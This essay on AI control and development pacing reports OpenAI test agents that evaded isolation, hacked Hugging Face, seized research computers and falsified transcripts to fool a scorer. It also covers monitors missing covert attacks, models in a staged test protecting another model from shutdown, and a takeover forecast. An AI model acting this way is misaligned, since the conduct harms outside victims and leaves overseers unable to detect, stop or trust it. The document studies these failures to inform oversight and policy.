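The supervisor could have prevented this by adding a new control in time. For example, vehicles might accept an order only if it carries a current authorisation for the region. If that brings the risk down to 0.6% and keeps 88% of service, F is no longer empty. Han and Boyle want supervisors to test such a replacement before the old control loses its effect. They admit that designing one is easy once somebody knows about the bypass but hard before then, and that agents may find ways around any single control.

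They ran no experiments, but they propose copying one group of agents into several branches, varying what the agents remember and how they delegate, and then giving every branch the same stop order. Researchers could compare groups optimised only for performance with groups that have fixed gates, regular reviews or planned replacements of old controls. Until someone runs these tests, nobody will know how often growth leaves no reversible paths, or whether a gate with little overhead would usually be enough.

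### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents provided an unplanned test in the summer of 2026. The company was measuring how well they could hack, with some safeguards switched off. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

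Agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal software service since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the tests. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. Much as in the delivery example, OpenAI had successfully switched off the old channel, but that no longer kept the agents apart.

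Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents for METR, with Greenblatt on contract from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

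One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Switching it off might not have ended the attack, because only nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to it, and the agents had other places to communicate. Many of the agents OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July also found the board and joined in.

### How the activity ended

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Fortune reports in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that when Hugging Face announced the break-in three days later, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer.

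OpenAI began its own shutdown only after an alert on 19 July about activity on its research computers. Agents in separate test runs had taken control of parts of those computers. One group, which used a different model, took control using material left behind by agents from earlier runs. Ending the earlier runs had therefore stopped those agents but not removed what they had made.

Staff halted the tests, and on 20 July they found evidence linking their agents to Hugging Face. By 23 July teams had reported shutting down everything running on that family of research models. On 29 July OpenAI found one more version still running and shut it down too. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also encrypted the main model and barred its researchers from using it.

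People stopped these systems, but it took them ten days from the July alert to find the last one. They had major advantages. OpenAI owned the computers, the agents weren't trying to survive, and outsiders had already noticed the damage.

### Emergency brakes

In June, OpenAI's responders needed a reason to stop a test. They are now expected to pause the activity if a serious alert pages them and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is also building tools to halt every run of a given type at once, and wants some shutdowns to happen automatically. It says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

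The new arrangements were soon tested, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. An alert followed within about a quarter of an hour, and a staff member responded in minutes. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to Stan. This was a much stronger response than in June.

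Other companies are also building tools to stop AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and block the credentials an agent needs. Salesforce says the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it. But an operator can block only the credentials it controls, and OpenAI's agents also used some that belonged to strangers.

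Anthropic has concentrated on detecting sabotage, which any method of stopping a system depends on. In tests connected with its older model Claude Opus 4.6, it ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so these results reveal little about how well it would catch ordinary misbehaviour. They are more relevant to a system that is trying to hide, and Axios reports that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system built to evade them.

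Some real incidents have also gone unnoticed for weeks. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, almost eight weeks later. The authorities said the agent hadn't obtained anyone's personal data. A shutdown button wouldn't have helped during those weeks, because nobody knew about the access.

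### Reassurance and alarm

The July attack was arguably mostly a failure of ordinary precautions. OpenAI ignored an early warning and ran dangerous tests on computers with a route to the internet. It had also removed safeguards that its customers' models have. In its later experiments, restoring the ChatGPT setup and instructions cut the models' tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than 100. Companies can fix all of these failures without solving any deep problem about AI.

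But OpenAI designed those experiments after learning what had gone wrong, and the next group of agents may fail differently. They will probably also be more capable, like the newer OpenAI models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, found the incident much more alarming than she had expected. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she argues that it was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as it built them. If the company, and later governments, relied on those systems for more and more of their work, people might discover the problem only when they could no longer act on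 it.

This forecast has several steps, and people could intervene at any of them. A company that paused its best models after one agent reached a chatbot would presumably do more if it found a hidden group. Cotra worries that it might not find one. The July agents focused on fooling an automated scorer, but she thinks they could easily have tried to fool human investigators instead. They had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The researchers saw only small-scale falsification but couldn't rule out more.

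Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze the evidence because they didn't have time to do it by hand. They noticed no lies in the model's work but weren't confident they would have caught them. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. If a future model did try to protect other agents, investigators who depended on it might conclude too early that they had shut everything down.

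Some evidence suggests that models would do this. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper from two University of California campuses in which researchers gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to preserve the other model. Doing this in a staged test is far easier than defeating a company's security team, and models may behave differently in real work. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on the July agents' lack of interest in surviving.

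On present evidence, AI developers can stop agents that run on the developers' own computers and don't resist, once somebody has noticed them. OpenAI expects attackers to use similar groups of agents soon, and attackers could run theirs on open-weight models, which no developer can recall.

### Too late or too expensive

A shutdown may come after the agents have done most of the harm. In July they took less than 13 hours to go from running their first commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of the company's computers. They also downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI learned of its role a week after the attack ended, too late for a shutdown to protect Hugging Face.

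Even an immediate alert might not be enough if agents were faster. Agents working about five times as fast could do those 13 hours of work before a shutdown as slow as the one in September. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish the ability to recover from the ability to intervene. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and OpenAI could rebuild its computers, but neither could make an outsider forget private information.

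How much a shutdown disrupts users also matters. Only a few OpenAI employees used the main research model behind the July attack, so no customers lost a service when the company shut it down. Anthropic's forced withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June was more disruptive because it cut off even users in the United Kingdom without warning, as NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out.

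In Han and Boyle's definition, shutting everything down satisfies any risk ceiling but doesn't qualify if people need any service. Greater dependence can therefore empty the set F even if the agents don't change. In the delivery example, the new gate keeps 88% of service, which is enough when people need 80%. If towns close their shops and come to need 90%, the gate no longer qualifies. The supervisor could still use it but might be unwilling to, so the soft point of no return can arrive even though every control works.

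Narrower controls would make it easier to decide to stop a system, as would confidence that the service could return quickly. But a quick return can be dangerous, as OpenAI found when it restarted its tests on 7 July. Han and Boyle suggest letting supervisors impose limited restrictions immediately, on little evidence, while requiring new evidence and independent approval to lift them. That would suit a research test, but staff at a hospital or power grid might hesitate to stop a system if getting approval to restart it could take weeks.

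## What extra time buys and what it costs

A slower pace would give developers time to test new controls before the old ones stop working, but it would also leave customers with weaker AI for longer. Supporters of pacing expect researchers to use the extra time to make AI safer, with sacrifices people can accept. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built an economic model to find out when that would work and what customers would lose.

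### Four ways to slow down

Gan's model tests proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options in August 2026. The group had spent most of a week on them and called them tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies may use their computing power only to serve customers. Regulators could enforce this quickly, but companies might stockpile training data, and their engineers could still find ways to run models more cheaply.

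A second option is to require an AI company to reserve minimum shares of its computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Outsiders often can't tell safety research from capability research, so the company would have to publish the code and results of its safety work, with a few exceptions. If it passed off capability research as safety work, it would pay the full cost of research that its competitors could also use. But a company that has to publish may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

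A third rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much shorter version. The rule slows development most when AI is speeding up its own progress, so people who doubt this will happen have little reason to object.

The last option is a risk ceiling. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would cap it at, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. The AI Futures Project likes this option best if regulators can do it well, because a company could earn the right to move faster by making its systems safer. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a government could use it to punish a company it disliked and nobody could prove that the assessors were biased. Even 1% a month is an enormous risk. US aviation rules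 allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure for each hour an aircraft flies.

### Two kinds of danger

Gan models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, a laboratory doubles its computing power every six months and normally gives 45% of it to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research.

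The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. Part of the danger comes from having a model of a given ability, and it builds up with every month the model exists. The rest comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. This second danger depends on how far the laboratory advances, however long it takes. Gan combines them in one equation:

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

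Here λ is the monthly hazard, or rate of catastrophe, h is the danger of having the current model, k is the danger of each unit of progress, and v is the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and raising S by about 0.69 halves the hazard of every later model.

If S stays at zero, slow development is more dangerous than fast development, because the laboratory takes the same dangerous steps but spends longer with each dangerous model. Delay helps mainly by giving researchers time to raise S.

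A regulator in the model promises to keep the total hazard from three companies below a ceiling of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% each. It also sets a deadline, promising that every level of ability will arrive no more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival doesn't overtake.

### Whether both promises can hold

Without any safety knowledge, just having the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach it.

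At the usual level of effort, safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month, so halving that hazard takes eight months. Moving all the laboratory's computing power into safety gives researchers 20 times as much but makes them only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of what they learn doesn't need dedicated computing power and that extra computing power has diminishing returns for the other half. At that speed, one halving takes 2.9 months, and all the halvings together take about 17.2 months.

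The laboratory has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. It could meet the ceiling in that time only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan's central estimate. At half that estimate, the halvings alone would take more than 34 months. No rule could then hold danger under the ceiling and delay to 12 months, whatever order the laboratory worked in. A regulator who can't rule out such low productivity would have to allow more danger or more delay.

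### Learn, then replay

The 57% figure is a minimum, because a laboratory that devotes everything to safety makes no other progress. Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy comes close to that minimum. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't make its models more capable. It then follows its original development path a year late.

By then it has four times as much computing power, so the capability research that would have taken half of the original total takes only an eighth of the new one, leaving seven-eighths for safety research. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the central estimate. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

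At the 69% level, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe over the whole period, which Gan compares with 75% at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the policy's benefit, because only the 75% figure is based on fully productive research. With equally productive research, the risk under learn-then-replay is 2%.

In the model, customers get no AI services for 30 months. They lose everything they would have had in the first two years but only 13% of the value over five years, because AI services grow so fast that the first two years account for about 7% of the five-year total. If the period of rapid progress took 36 months at full speed, customers would wait 48 months and lose 43% of the five-year value.

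The policy reduces services less if the regulator has good evidence that safety research works. At the central estimate, the laboratory could learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39% of its computing power. This would reduce services by 4.1% over five years, but still by about half over two years. An 8% risk would remain, because the laboratory does only as much safety work as the ceiling requires.

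Gan doesn't adjust these losses for the chance that a catastrophe ends the services. If we assume that a catastrophe would end them, and ignore the small amount customers receive beforehand, customers gain from the delay when research is at the central estimate. Full speed then delivers about 25% of its potential five-year value on average, while the strictest version of learn-then-replay delivers about 85%.

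A real company might not survive to deliver them. The replay works because computing power quadruples during the first year, and Gan assumes this happens whatever the laboratory does. A company that turned away every paying customer would struggle to buy the chips. The cheaper version has the same problem for 7.5 months, so either policy would probably need public money or very patient investors.

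### What the same year buys under different rules

Gan also tests the AI Futures Project's options and two variants. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under each. All except the last use a year of delay, and the risk at full speed is 75% in both columns.

| Rule | Research at the central estimate | Research a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% |
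| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 20% | 54% |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 63% | 69% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | over 99% |
| Older models for AI research | 68% | 87% |
| More safety research at customers' expense, no delay | 46% | 68% |

The last rule cuts the risk far more than a year-long pause with no extra computing power for safety. How a laboratory uses its resources can therefore matter more than how long it waits.

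The risk ceiling does badly because Gan has the laboratory slow down only as much as the ceiling requires. The laboratory reaches the ceiling after about 13 months and then spends a long time just below it, so a small monthly danger adds up. At a hazard of 0.0492 a month, the chance of catastrophe over 30 months would be 77%, which is no better than at full speed. When research is weak, the laboratory has to slow down more and spends even longer near the ceiling.

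Learn-then-replay stays under the same ceiling and leaves a 2% risk. To get this result, a regulator would have to either specify how a company should comply or cap the total danger over the whole period. Gan suggests such a cap, which would limit the risk directly.

The timing of a pause matters too. The AI Futures Project objects that minimum shares provide most of their extra time early, while AI is still weak, and would rather slow down late, when AI can help more with safety. Amodei and Bostrom also expect researchers to learn more from stronger systems. In Gan's main scenario, pausing at the start is still best, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, because early knowledge protects every later model. If half of the early knowledge also stops working as models improve, the best pause starts after nine months and lowers the final risk from 30% to 27%.

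Waiting much longer is dangerous in this model. If development runs at full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. By month 16, an extra month at the usual safety effort adds more danger than it removes, because the AI at that point is already so hazardous. Bostrom's late pause looks better largely because his model places the danger at launch.

If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the risk by about 5 percentage points. An early one-year pause still lowers it by about 5 points, because the laboratory resumes with more computing power and passes through the dangerous levels faster. The pause's benefit here depends on assuming that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, worries that computing power left unused during an international pause could allow a sudden jump afterwards.

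### Where the numbers come from

The figures in Gan's scenario are judgments rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project wrote that it was "highly uncertain" and gave the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example". In the same example, strict risk assessment cut the danger to about 40%.

Gan calculates the productivity of safety research from those two percentages by treating the strict regime as a one-year pause at the start, with no growth in computing power. If a year of ordinary safety work cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, it must remove about 8.3% of later hazard each month. But the AI Futures Project was describing a different regime, and it could easily have chosen another number. If it had chosen 60% instead of 40%, the same method would give about 3.6% a month. With the ceiling unchanged, the laboratory would need between 31 and 32 months with all its computing power on safety,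 and both promises would be impossible to keep.

The 75% is also far higher than most estimates. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of researchers with medians between 5% and 10%. Gan's productivity thresholds stay the same at these lower risks, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk is 5% and the ceiling stays at 0.0492, the hazard at full speed peaks at about 0.044, so the ceiling would never slow anyone down.

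Delay can still be worthwhile when the starting risk is lower. In Gan's model, a one-year pause that moves research computing power to safety would reduce a 5% risk to about 0.8%, or to about 2.9% if safety research were a quarter as productive, and to 4.4% if it did nothing. Carlsmith's test for people alive today requires a cut of at least 1 percentage point, which the first two cases meet and the third doesn't. Someone with a fairly ordinary view of the danger could therefore support a year's delay, provided safety research is at least modestly productive.

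Another gap in the model favours delay. The main figures exclude any danger after AI outperforms the top experts. Gan justifies this by supposing that such a system, if people still control it, could help align its successors. If the danger continued past that point, even a successful replay would leave more than a 2% risk.

### How productive safety research is

Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, and in some cases training has greatly lowered that rate. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on older Claude models that sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the reasons for behaving well lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set lowered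 it to about 1%.

A fall from 22% to 1% is about four and a half halvings. Researchers need 5.8 halvings of the danger in Gan's model, but a test score isn't a reliable measure of that danger. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases similar to the test improved the score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Such training can even do harm, because developers lose a way to detect a problem that is still there.

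A different kind of training did carry over. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a very different situation from an AI deciding whether to blackmail someone. The model matched the best test results after training on 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 85 million, and it did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Teaching a model why some actions are better seems to work better than showing it what to do.

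Seven months later another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), gave a gloomier account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow situations. The two accounts are compatible. Lindsey was describing how such efforts often turn out, and Kutasov and colleagues had found some methods that worked on older models in the situations they tested, but had also seen training fail to carry over.

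A plan like Gan's depends most on whether knowledge gained now will still help make much stronger models safe. If only half of that knowledge remains useful, learn-then-replay needs safety research to be 7% more productive than the central estimate, instead of 31% less productive. Some protection is already weakening. Developers often catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a laboratory had spent a year perfecting this kind of monitoring, some of that work would no longer be useful.

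Good behaviour today may also reveal little about the hardest problems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), wrote that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. If he is right, researchers could make fast progress for years on problems that matter less than the ones ahead.

Two recent results are more hopeful. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. If agents can do this work, a laboratory could use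 computing power to improve safety much faster than Gan assumes. In a version of the model where safety research grows with computing power, the risk ceiling leaves a danger of about 1% instead of 65%.

But Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests could already measure. An agent can try hundreds of ideas against a test of deception, but nobody has a test for whether a system would seize power once it could. A model 4.7 times larger is also a small step compared with the advance Gan describes.

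The other result comes from interpretability. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi discussed a claim by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that researchers can now understand most neurons in very large models. In a preliminary check of one model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the units he examined had one main job. An older figure was 1.7%, but thezvi warned that the two aren't comparable. He considered the work important but didn't think it showed that interpretability would soon be solved. Even when researchers know what each part of a model responds to, they are still far from knowing what the whole system will do.

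None of these studies shows how much a month of research lowers the chance of catastrophe, a number a regulator would need to use Gan's model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers can't put a model in every possible situation, so they have to rely on tests that stand in for real use. Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In one OpenAI study, the models that thought most about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in the tests, contrary to what most people would expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. Tests can therefore help show which of two models is safer, but not how dangerous either one is.

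In late November, Anthropic also postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. At Gan's usual rate, six weeks would remove about 11% of later hazard, or about 23% if the computing power for capability research also went to safety. The 18,000 repairs show that the staff had plenty of useful work to do, but they can't confirm either figure, because most of the problems may have been minor and nobody knows how many remain.

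### How much risk growth can justify

A slowdown could postpone more than the services Gan measures. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the benefits that could be delayed. It would therefore act only once automated AI research passed a danger threshold. Companies would then get incentives to move computing power and staff either into spreading existing AI or into making further automation safer. Spreading existing AI would please customers sooner, but it reduces risk much less in Gan's model, where a pause that serves customers leaves a 63% risk and one that funds safety research leaves 20%.

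In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) asked how much extinction risk a planner acting for humanity should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. They expect growth to rise towards 20% to 30% a year if AI can do all valuable work, because machines, unlike workers, can be built without limit. At those rates, an economy becomes 1,000 times larger in roughly 26 to 38 years.

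They found that a planner with a realistic dislike of risk would pay a great deal to prevent extinction. If the danger couldn't be reduced to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI. That preference can reverse only if extra wealth keeps adding to human welfare without limit, and even then the planner would pay a very large amount for safety.

An invented example shows why this assumption matters so much. Suppose a year of life today is worth six times a year's spending, and AI will either make everyone permanently richer or kill everyone at once. Economists often use γ to measure how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. In this kind of calculation, a higher γ also means a stronger dislike of risk. The table gives the highest chance of extinction a planner would accept.

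| γ | Everyone 10 times richer | Everyone 1,000 times richer | Unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 54% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% | 8% |

When γ is 1, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to welfare, so enough growth can justify almost any risk. When γ is 2 or 3, welfare has an upper limit. People who are ten times richer are already close to that limit, so another hundredfold increase hardly changes how much risk they would accept.

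With these numbers, no planner in the middle column would accept the 75% risk of full speed in Gan's scenario. A planner with a γ of 2 would accept the 8% risk left by the cheapest learn-then-replay policy. A planner with a γ of 3 would narrowly reject it, because the exact limit is 7.7%, and would probably choose the stricter version, which leaves 2%. These limits are the highest risks a planner would tolerate, so one who could cheaply reduce the danger further should still do so.

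Longer lives change the calculation more than greater wealth does. Bostrom's thresholds are so much higher because a limit on the value of money doesn't limit the value of extra years. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly extend life, and thinks a tenfold rise in income would satisfy most people, has little reason to accept a large risk for faster growth.

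## Whether rivals would allow a slower pace

Growiec and Prettner's planner can choose one pace for all of humanity, but a government or company can only choose its own. A country that decides against superintelligence could keep every AI system inside its borders under control and still lose a war to a rival with better ones, or be attacked by agents that had escaped from a foreign laboratory. Gan's regulator allows only 12 months of delay because of such rivals.

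A company can drop out of the race by itself, and Carlsmith gives some reasons why one might. Its leaders may refuse to risk destroying humanity even if someone else will, and they could spend the company's resources on safety research that every developer can use. But the companies still racing would be about as dangerous as before.

### A stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, so both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Carlsmith thinks the race may be closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, and the hare if not.

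In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first runs a 50% risk of human extinction and otherwise gets a world order it likes. If its rival builds it first, the risk is 60%, and any survivors live under the rival's order. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the world order is somewhere between those two.

Carlsmith doesn't say how much each outcome is worth, so these values are invented: each country values extinction at 0, its own order at 100, its rival's at 40 and the compromise at 70. A country that rushes alone can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50. One that goes slowly while its rival rushes can expect 0.4 × 40 = 16. If both go slowly, each can expect 0.9 × 70 = 63. If both rush and are equally likely to finish first, each can expect the average of 50 and 16, which is 33.

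| This country's choice | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 63 | 16 |
| Rush | 50 | 33 |

The rival faces the same numbers. Each country does better by going slowly if the other does and by rushing if the other rushes, so either pattern can last once both expect it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by rushing whatever the other did.

Even in a stag hunt with these numbers, going slowly is a country's better choice only if its rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can therefore be self-fulfilling. If each government tells its public that the other will certainly cheat, both will rush, although neither wanted to.

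The game can also be easier than a stag hunt. Two rushed projects might be more dangerous than one, because either could go wrong. If the combined risk were above about 77%, a country would do better to go slowly even if its rival rushed.

### Beliefs that restart the race

Different values or beliefs can make the same example a race again. Suppose a government considers life under its rival's order no better than extinction. If it values the compromise halfway between the two orders, the compromise's value falls from 70 to 50, and mutual restraint is worth only 45. Rushing alone is still worth 50, which is more than mutual restraint, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This happens whenever the government values its rival's order at less than about 11.

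A government may also doubt that a slower pace would make AI much safer. With the original values, rushing alone is better unless mutual restraint cuts the risk from 50% to below about 29%. The progress that safety research makes in a year therefore matters for diplomacy too.

The hardest case is a government that sees no danger and expects to win. If it gives itself a 90% chance of finishing first, a race is worth 94 to it and mutual restraint only 70. Carlsmith points out that this is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because such a government wouldn't want an agreement even if everyone kept to it. One such government is enough to restart the race, because if its rival is certain it will race, the rival's best response is to race too.

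### What Washington wants

President Trump's public position in September was close to that last case. The day after Amodei called for pacing, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he also called the industry's warnings a hoax and said robots were not going to take over the world. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he thought winning would itself help with the risks.

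David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hobble newer competitors. He told companies frightened by their own unreleased models to slow down without waiting for permission. He argued that they already had a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. But legal claims matter less to a company that expects its rivals to take the whole market if it slows down, and foreign developers may never have to answer to an American court.

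After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His tone then softened a little. According to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*, he told a rally in October that AI could become "too super". The article also reported that he and the heads of the largest technology companies had signed an agreement on internal monitoring, independent audits and safety committees on company boards.

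On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if the guardrails are narrow, but they leave little room for a shared limit on the speed of AI development.

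### What Beijing wants

Amodei asked for cooperation with China and continued limits on its access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry answered his essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on Amodei's terms would look like.

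A few days later, Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* called for one safety framework for both countries. It also accused American companies of using fear of AI to keep competitors out, which is nearly what Sacks had said.

Chinese officials have nevertheless treated loss of control as a real possibility. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traced the idea to a safety framework of September 2024, which acknowledged that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A second version a year later added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi said AI should "always remain under human control".

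The strongest warning came in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also wrote that no country could manage such risks alone, and blamed unilateral export controls for destroying the trust that joint risk assessment would need.

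Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs noted that the essay doesn't call for slowing down and may express only the journal's own view. Chinese companies are also openly pursuing recursive self-improvement. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

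So Beijing has publicly accepted that the danger is real, which is one of the beliefs a stag hunt requires. It hasn't said that a slower pace would reduce the danger, or that it expects the United States to keep to one. A follow-up commentary, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), proposed starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Amodei would also start small, but with a ban on AI help for biological weapons and safety tests before release (The Indian Express). Working together on disaster relief might build trust, but neither country would learn from it how fast the other was building more capable AI.

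### The incident channel

At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits by November (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Officials still had to settle the details of the channel when Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

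The two leaders did agree at that meeting that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement in an interview, where he also said the US would restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a war. If AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, the US government could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face only a week after the attack ended. In a similar case, an American official could sincerely deny any American involvement. The hotline would work much better if companies had to detect such incidents quickly and report them to their governments.

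It also doesn't show how fast either country is developing AI. In the example, it might make each government a little more confident in the other, but probably not enough to reach 57% by itself.

### How long the lead would last

Trump said in September that the United States was ahead by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that some people said two years. Other evidence suggests a smaller lead. Zhipu's answer to Mythos Preview came only about five months after Anthropic announced it, although Anthropic already had Mythos before then and the comparison covers only cyberattack tools.

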